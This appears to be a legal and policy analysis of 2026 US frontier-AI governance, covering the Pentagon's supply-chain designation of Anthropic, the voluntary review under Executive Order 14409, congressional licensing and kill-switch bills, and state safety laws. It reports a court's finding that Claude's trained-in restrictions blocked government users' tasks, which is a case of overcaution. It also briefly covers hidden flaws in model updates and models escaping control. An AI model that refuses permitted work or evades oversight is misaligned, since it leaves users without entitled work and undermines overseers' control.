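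Section 3252 lets the secretary of defense exclude a risky supplier from certain sensitive systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command or weapons. It does not let him keep the supplier out of other agencies. A contractor facing an ordinary ban gets a chance to respond first, but section 3252 omits that step, presumably because most adversaries are foreign. Congress instead required the secretary to consult procurement officials and find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

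Hegseth's post went far beyond this. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute let him bar military contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, they also told the court that the formal designation still let a contractor use Claude for non-military work, or even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system.

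### Why "trust" was not enough

The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it cannot alter a model, switch it off or see the Pentagon's prompts after delivering it. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon tests each version before using it.

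The government's lawyers then argued that a future version might contain hidden flaws that testing would miss. But nobody can fully inspect the workings of any large model, and the lawyers conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their only remaining argument was "trust", which the Pentagon said it had lost partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

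Judge Rita Lin did not think distrust could justify the designation. Many software suppliers could hide something in an update, and the Pentagon had given no articulable reason to think that Anthropic would. A company that argues openly about contract terms is not committing the covert sabotage that section 3252 addresses. If the secretary could designate any supplier he distrusted, the statute's limits would have no effect.

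Lin also thought that officials had not acted as though they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the same model, and the day after the designation Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model for cybersecurity. The email damages the government's case most, because a government might have to rely on a supplier it distrusts but would hardly come close to signing a new contract with one it suspected of sabotage.

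Thayer filed a brief for the government in the Washington case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when the supplier of an essential AI system keeps control over its lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin's judgment left the Pentagon free to do.

### The claims in California

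Lin had temporarily blocked all three actions on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on every claim but one. She did so by summary judgment, which lets a judge decide claims without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute.

For its claim of retaliation for speech, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government called the matter a contract dispute. Lin replied that the limits on military AI are a matter of public concern even when they come up in a negotiation. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his post, and Michael had treated the company's statements to the press as part of the risk in his memo.

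The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same thing if Anthropic had kept quiet. But it had told the court that it would fear secret changes to the model under any contract. Lin concluded that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment by accepting the Pentagon's terms, which made it hard to attribute the punishment to the company's refusal.

**Due process.** The Fifth Amendment generally requires notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away a protected interest. A reputation is not a protected interest by itself, but Anthropic had also lost its right to compete for government work. Lin found no emergency that justified skipping these steps. Advance notice would have let the company correct the Pentagon's mistake about its access to deployed models.

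**Excess of statutory authority.** The government admitted that the ban on contractors had no legal basis. The formal designation failed because Anthropic's conduct did not fit the statutory definition and Hegseth had not followed the required procedure. He had stated that milder measures were unavailable, but neither the record nor his letters to Congress discussed any. The risk assessment came from Michael instead of the under secretary for intelligence.

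**Arbitrary action.** The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to give genuine reasons for their decisions. Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result, and the government's explanation changed during the lawsuit. Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. In a related ruling, she found that the Pentagon and eight other agencies acted without legal authority when they ordered an end to their use of Claude.

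Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering every agency to stop using its products. The company had cited procurement statutes only in passing, and under Supreme Court precedent a claim that a president exceeded his authority under a statute is not automatically a constitutional one. The loss made little practical difference, because Lin relied on other grounds to stop the agencies from carrying out the order.

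### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Congress passed section 4713 in 2018 as part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. It resembles section 3252, but its definition of supply chain risk is broader:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Last verb in the list of threats | "subvert" | "manipulate" |
| Notice to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Required beforehand, except in urgent cases |
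| Ruling on Anthropic | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But the court agreed to move quickly and heard argument on 19 May.

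The black-box problem had hurt the government in California because it applied to every supplier, but it seemed to help in Washington. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested at the May argument that unpredictable technology, combined with distrust of the vendor, was enough to see a risk.

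The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once. A recent dispute over an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin had found similar evidence less alarming. One set of refusals affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped resolve it. Amodei had also assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation.

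Anthropic argued that section 4713, like section 3252, was aimed at hostile actors. The majority disagreed. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) says the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, neither of which requires a bad motive. The majority's test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, thinks the ruling could turn a defence against foreign spying into a way to pressure contractors.

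Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the statute as addressing "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable. A drone maker that openly sells aircraft programmed to avoid airports could arguably count as a risk if the Pentagon objected to that feature.

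The text gives each side some support. Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", and attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests the others do not all require malice. But "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with "sabotage", and judges often read a general word in light of the more specific words before it. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the legislative history also points to a different kind of threat from the one the majority described.

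The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had given the company prompt notice of the exclusion and then a fair chance to contest it. It rejected the speech claim after finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favoured regulating AI.

### Deference and the remaining appeals

The two courts ruled on different statutes, so both rulings on the designations could be correct. Lin also had more evidence of punishment, since she reviewed the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain. The courts' findings on Anthropic's speech are harder to reconcile, because both courts were explaining the same dispute.

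The courts also differed on how far to defer to the government. The D.C. Circuit majority gave the Pentagon "more deference" because the case involved national security assessments. Lin accepted that officials deserve deference on security, but quoted the Supreme Court's statement in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* that such concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". She could apply that principle without second-guessing a military prediction, because the government had abandoned its main technical claim and offered no evidence that its existing tests were inadequate.

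On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to the petition as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would grant it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch.

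The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which put the appeal on hold at both sides' request pending a ruling from the D.C. Circuit. The appeal was still on hold when Lin issued her final judgment in August. Her judgment protects Anthropic from the wider ban and the boycott, but the Pentagon can still exclude Claude under section 4713.

### Why the rulings do not settle the power to regulate capabilities

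Both statutes concern what the government buys, so even a valid designation leaves Anthropic free to train Claude and sell it to the public. The Pentagon's complaint was also nearly the opposite of a safety regulator's, since Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and wanted fewer limits on their use. Neither court had to decide whether the government may restrict a model because it can do something dangerous.

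Lin's reasoning on retaliation could still matter in such a case, because it depends on why officials acted, not on which statute they used. If an official refused a release licence while denouncing the developer's politics, the developer could bring a similar claim. The government would have a better defence if it had applied a published test to every comparable model.

Her reasoning about the evidence would be less useful against an export control, because ECRA doesn't let courts review such controls for arbitrariness. Proof that rival models posed the same risk might still help a developer show that officials had a hidden motive.

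## Federal review by agreement in 2026, and the bills that would make it law

The Pentagon had leverage over Anthropic because it was a customer. Other parts of the government relied on developers' cooperation to review frontier models before release in 2026. President Trump set up this voluntary review on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, which gives no agency the power to stop a release. By December, members of Congress had proposed several bills that would create that power.

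### Executive Order 14409

The order came two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but cancelled the signing. According to PBS, he told reporters he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China. The earlier draft allowed for a 90-day government review. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes that review as voluntary, while The Next Web calls it mandatory.

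The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to prepare a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what test result makes a model a "covered frontier model", after consulting White House advisers and the agency that defends civilian networks. Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days. They can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get early access.

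The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If a developer plans to give a model to banks and utilities on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, officials could have it from 2 August, 60 days before the public.

The threshold measures a capability directly instead of relying on training compute, but the only capability it measures is hacking. A model that could help an amateur make a pathogen would not be covered if it was bad at breaking into computers. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the order itself does not define "covered frontier model". Keeping the test secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA applies the same standard to every company.

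The Commerce Department has only a consulting role in this process, although its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tested models. Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed in May to let CAISI evaluate their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

Trump cited "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" as his authority, without naming a statute. Biden had needed the Defense Production Act because he wanted to require reports. A president can ask a company for help without such a law, and a developer that declines does not violate the order. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

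That clause only stops officials from using the order as a source of licensing power. It does not take away powers they have under other laws, which section 5(a) expressly preserves. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export control law to require Anthropic to get a licence. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an essay by Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the administration's actions a "stark contradiction" of section 3(c). They certainly contradict its spirit, but whether the export control order was lawful depends on the export statute.

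Under Section 5(c), the order creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government. If officials kept a model for 60 days instead of 30, or showed it to too many people, the developer could not sue them for violating the order. To sue, it would need a written agreement with the government or another law to rely on, such as one protecting trade secrets.

### What developers agreed to

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 model on 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic. It had shown officials the model and its launch plans beforehand. The company wrote that it would begin, "at their request," with a small group of trusted partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company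 the "green light" for a broad launch.

The agencies' framework was not due until August, so OpenAI limited its release before the voluntary process was complete. There is no public evidence of what officials would have done if the company had refused.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. On 9 September, a group of organisations asked Trump to release it in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists basic facts still unknown in October, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may also share them with foreign governments.

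A lawsuit also seeks the framework's release. Such suits usually rely on the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to disclose their records but exempts properly classified information and companies' confidential business information. A judge could order an agency to release the framework's procedures but let it withhold the hacking test, because the Act requires agencies to separate what they can disclose from what they cannot.

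On 29 September Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred name for AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the six signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, and the White House was considering making the commitments binding.

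In early December the White House gave developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) adds that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A voluntary accord cannot let an agency fine a company for missing these dates. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a company's claims as deceptive if it advertised audits that never took place. Trump would need a statute, existing or new, to make the audits compulsory, though agencies could require them in contracts for AI they buy.

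The New York Times reported in December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Both companies had found weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) announced no pause but said the companies had restricted access to the findings.

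The reported request went beyond Executive Order 14409, which concerns access to models before release and does not mention stopping research. It resembles the voluntary arrangement an academic study group recommended in 1981, under which cryptographers would send their papers to the NSA before publishing them. A compulsory version would raise the same prior restraint problem as the injunction against *The Progressive*.

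### The argument that this is licensing without law

Conner argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system. Officials decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, although Congress never gave them that power. The order against Anthropic is an implied threat to any developer that refuses. He thinks OpenAI's decision on GPT-5.6 shows that the threat worked.

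Some critics on the right share these concerns, including the free-market group R Street. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025, and his co-author Kevin Frazier doubted that existing emergency laws could support compulsory review. If they are right, officials were getting some things by request that they could not have ordered under those laws.

Conner thinks secrecy makes the problem worse. Officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude its Democratic counterpart. They could also hold back one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. Conner does not claim that either has happened. A published standard would make such favouritism easier to detect, but the public has none.

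The administration's defenders can argue that the companies agreed to federal review. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston described the order as a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". The May agreements support this view, because Google, Microsoft and xAI accepted testing before the government had used export controls against any model. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI agreed willingly to review of GPT-5.6, which it announced while Fable 5 was still unavailable.

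The risks were also urgent, and Congress had passed no law to deal with them. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Officials can make a request faster than Congress can pass a statute, and they can adjust it as they learn more about a model. But urgency does not explain why the government would keep its procedures secret for months after it had finished them.

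Inaction by Congress also does not give the president new powers. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War without authority from Congress or the Constitution. The case would be a serious obstacle to an order forcing developers into the framework. It does not stop the president from asking them to join, so the legality of the current system depends on whether companies are really free to refuse.

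### What a company could challenge

A developer would have trouble suing over a request alone. The Administrative Procedure Act generally lets courts review "final agency action". Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final when the agency has finished making its decision and the decision has legal consequences. OpenAI could have ignored the request and released GPT-5.6 to everyone. The government would then have had to accept the release or issue an order that a court could review, at least to the limited extent that export control law allows.

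The framework itself might be easier to challenge if officials treat it as binding. In *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (2000), the D.C. Circuit set aside Environmental Protection Agency guidance on air pollution permits that the agency said was not binding. The agency was applying the guidance as a rule without having put it through public comment. A developer could make the same argument if, for example, an official told it that no model could go on sale until the NSA had finished testing. The government would probably answer that the framework falls under the exemption for military and foreign affairs.

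The First Amendment also limits informal pressure by officials. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court held that these notices were unconstitutional censorship, even though the commission had no power to ban a book. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court let the NRA pursue a claim that a New York official had pressured insurers to drop it because of its views. To identify coercion, judges consider the official's wording and power over the recipient, whether the recipient understood the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned consequences.

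OpenAI would have had mixed evidence on these factors. The recent order against Anthropic could make even a polite request sound threatening, but no public record shows an official mentioning consequences to OpenAI. The company would also have had to show that releasing a model is speech, which no court has decided. Officials worried about hacking also have a better justification than officials who dislike a group's opinions.

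Customers who sued would face a different obstacle. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users complained that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court held that they could not sue, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for moderating content. A customer waiting for GPT-5.6 could at least have cited OpenAI's statement that it had limited access at the government's request. But the administration cleared the model 12 days later, before a lawsuit could have made much progress.

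### The bills in Congress

A statute could replace these informal requests with a duty and a power that courts can review. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three of the four main proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None of the three would displace stronger state laws. The fourth, the AI Kill Switch Act, focuses on shutting down systems that go wrong.

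| Bill | Who tests the models | Power over a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Revised by Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, without the original Republican sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developer needs approval before release | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
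| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block a release or order an emergency halt | Discussion draft published on 2 December |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not mainly a testing bill | Government can shut down or restrict risky models | Unveiled in the House in July |

**The FRONTIER Act** began as H.R. 9925, a bipartisan bill that Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed on 23 July with Trahan among the cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its duties, which increased with the developer's size, included risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports. Obernolte's office said the bill would prevent a "patchwork of state regulations". The revised bill no longer has that aim.

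The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) concentrates on "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve certain dangerous conduct, such as help with a biological or nuclear weapon. The definition depends on capability and likely harm, so using a lot of computing to train a model does not by itself make it a catastrophic risk. In August, House Democrat Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on keeping models contained, in response to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

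**The MONITOR Act** would come closest to the FDA's approval system for medical devices, except that it would apply based on how advanced a model is, regardless of its intended use. Democratic senator Adam Schiff presented it as oversight of "the most advanced" and "most dangerous" AI development, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. An important legal difference is that a developer could no longer refuse to take part and still release its model.

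**The SAFE AI Act** would regulate more of a company's internal work. Government evaluators would test models before the developer used them internally as well as before release, and models would have to meet federal safety standards. CAISI could also require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or how much computing power and other inputs they use. Hashim and colleagues say this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

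The draft's sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. In her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs says the emergency power would apply when a model poses a "serious and immediate danger". According to the release, the legislation would also include civil penalties and due process.

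**The AI Kill Switch Act** is also a response to the OpenAI incident. According to the office of Rep. Lieu, one of its sponsors, the bill would require the largest developers to be able to shut down their systems, to report incidents and to preserve records for investigators. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that the government could also shut down or restrict risky models itself. Like a shutdown under the Communications Act, this power would do little about copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

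### How the new powers would fare in court

Any of these bills would avoid the main legal problems with the June order. Congress can regulate products sold across state lines, so the government would not have to argue that answering a prompt is an export. (The Remote Access Security Act would only extend the existing export power.) Clear wording would also satisfy the major questions doctrine.

The right to challenge a decision matters just as much. Unless Congress provides otherwise, the Administrative Procedure Act would let a developer argue in court that a refusal was arbitrary, for instance because the department had cleared a rival model with the same abilities. Under export control law, the developer could not make that argument. Conner wants court review and public disclosure whenever a president restricts a model under any law, and suggests that Congress might also be able to override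 the decision. An override would have to be a law, signed by the president or passed over a veto, because the Supreme Court struck down congressional vetoes that skipped those steps in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

The government can sometimes act first and hold a hearing later. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let officials immediately stop dangerous mining, because operators could get a prompt review afterwards. An emergency halt under the SAFE AI Act could work the same way. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would be harder to defend if courts treat releasing a model as speech, because it would then need the same safeguards as other licences for speech. Testing a model before a company uses it internally raises less of a First Amendment problem, because the company is not trying to publish anything.

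The bills would have treated Fable 5 differently. Under the MONITOR Act, Anthropic could not have released it on 9 June without approval. Under the SAFE AI Act's emergency power, the Commerce Secretary could have halted it for both Americans and foreigners, but would have needed better evidence than the bypass that Amazon's researchers reported. The government might have had such evidence, and a court could have asked to see it.

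### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's objection

Anthropic has also asked Congress to let the government block models, but the first version of its proposal was narrow. The company has promoted its Advanced AI Framework since June and turned it into a confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as payment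 did not depend on the results.

The draft uses the same numbers as the July FRONTIER Act, but requiring an "imminent" risk makes its test much stricter. A model that could help someone make a pathogen over the next year might pose a serious risk without posing an imminent one. The draft would also displace some state laws. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. That is plausible, because a judge could treat a new law with a high threshold as a sign that Congress did not want officials to use older laws to block models that fall below it.

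Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training. Blocking training would let the government act before there was a finished model to steal or release. He also suggested that developers have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

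David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape regulation to suit themselves (*AI leaders beg*, Axios, December 2026). The concern is reasonable, since a company with a large compliance staff can absorb the cost of audits more easily than a new competitor can. Critics also had reason to suspect self-interest in the October draft, though they complained that it was too weak. The proposed wait is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would most hurt the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

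Congress has little time to settle these disagreements before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill not passed by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress under Democratic control.

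## California's vetoed bill and the state laws that followed

While Congress debated its bills, California, New York and Illinois passed safety laws for frontier models. All three laws descend from SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have made it illegal to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The three laws instead require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

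### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill applied to a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Because a model had to meet both tests, coverage depended partly on the price of computing. If cloud prices halved, a $150 million training run would cost $75 million and fall outside the bill, though the model would be just as capable. The bill also covered anyone who retrained a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. A state agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year from 2027.

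The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) targeted "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that committed a serious crime with little human oversight. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

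The developer's duties would have started before the model existed:

- **Before training**, it had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol describing its tests and the conditions for a shutdown.
- **Before release**, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The same duty applied before the company used the model internally for anything except training and evaluation.
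- **After release**, it had to hire an independent auditor every year, send the state a signed statement of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable critical harm. The developer would have judged this risk itself, without needing state approval, but the Attorney General could have sued if it judged badly. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model with $200 million of training compute, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a repeat. The Attorney General could also have asked a court for an injunction.

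Supporters of the bill argued in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that developers could still publish a model's weights after testing it. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, so developers did not have to recall weights that others had downloaded. But they did have to consider what others might do with the model, including removing its safeguards. That would have made releasing the weights of a very capable model much riskier for its developer than selling access to it.

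### The veto

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) warned that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

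These objections have different remedies. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a law needs a better measure of capability than training compute. If the danger depends on where people deploy a model, the law should regulate uses, as the FDA does with medical software. The complaint about basic functions overstated the bill's reach, because a developer would have had to assess each covered model for catastrophic harm, not each task that customers gave it. A firm that used the model to summarise emails would have had few or no new duties.

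Wang and colleagues make a stronger version of the argument about deployment, pointing out that the harm a model causes depends on how users behave, how other firms adapt it and what safeguards surround it. A developer that tests a model in isolation before release cannot observe most of this, so the assessment SB 1047 required might have missed where harm arises.

Newsom remained open to state regulation when he vetoed the bill. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, and that the state had a role in addressing AI's national security risks. Exactly one year later, he signed SB 53, California's next frontier AI bill.

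### Regulating uses, models or companies

The argument over SB 1047 was partly about what a law should apply to. A company might train a model that can find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. A hospital's security staff could use it to find and repair weaknesses in their network, but a criminal gang could also use it to lock the hospital out and demand a ransom.

A law that regulates uses can treat the hospital and the gang differently, because breaking into someone else's computer is already a crime and repairing your own is not. During the dispute over Fable 5, R Street Institute pointed out that people commonly use such a model to read code and fix its flaws. It quoted a researcher who thought the people who had reported the problem were only "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". A rule that forced the developer to remove this ability would also take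 it away from the hospital.

The developer also cannot predict everything its customers will do. Wang and colleagues compare it to a telephone maker, which is not liable when criminals plan a robbery by phone. They warn that companies can design around rules based on technical features. For example, European rules on genetically modified crops applied to plants altered with recombinant DNA, so some seed producers switched to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, which may be just as risky. An AI developer could similarly look for a training method that produced the same hacking ability with fewer than 10^26 operations.

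The first argument for regulating the model is that a gang of hackers is already breaking the law, so another rule about use will not deter it. The gang may also operate from a country that does not extradite hackers. The danger exists before anyone uses the model, because a thief could copy the weights while the developer was still testing them. A regulator can also supervise one developer much more easily than millions of users. Caputo (2025) notes that compute thresholds put the burden on the large companies best able to bear it, though he shares the doubts about how well compute tracks capability.

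Wang and colleagues accept technical triggers as a last resort if three conditions hold: rules on use are impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the rule's benefits outweigh its harms. The flaw-finding model probably meets the severity condition. There is also a good case that it meets the impracticality condition, because hacking offers few other chances to intervene. Someone who gets help designing a pathogen still needs biological materials and a laboratory, which governments can monitor, but a hacker needs little more than a computer and an internet connection.

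It is harder to show that a ban would do more good than harm, because defenders need the same ability. That favours a rule limiting who gets access instead, much like the limits Anthropic placed on Mythos 5.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead, partly because the ability might not come from any single model. A developer could have dozens of small models work together to find flaws, each trained with far less compute than the threshold. Rules on the company would cover the whole system and avoid arguments over when an updated model becomes a new one. The company could report on its systems at regular intervals and whenever it made a decision likely to add a major capability.

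Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread well beyond the largest developers, a case for which they "do not have any very good answer." They are less worried that a large developer would split itself into small companies to avoid the law, because courts already know how to treat related companies as one.

In the case of the flaw-finding model, regulating the company seems the best way to reach a large developer, but criminal law is still needed to reach the gang. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a compromise that uses a compute threshold to identify the companies but imposes duties covering their wider conduct. The three states chose something close to this.

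### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 covers "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and later refinement. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

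New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used a $100 million training-cost test like the one in SB 1047. The final version adopted California's definitions instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois followed with SB 315, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as substantially harmonised.

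| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits start a year later |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
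| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

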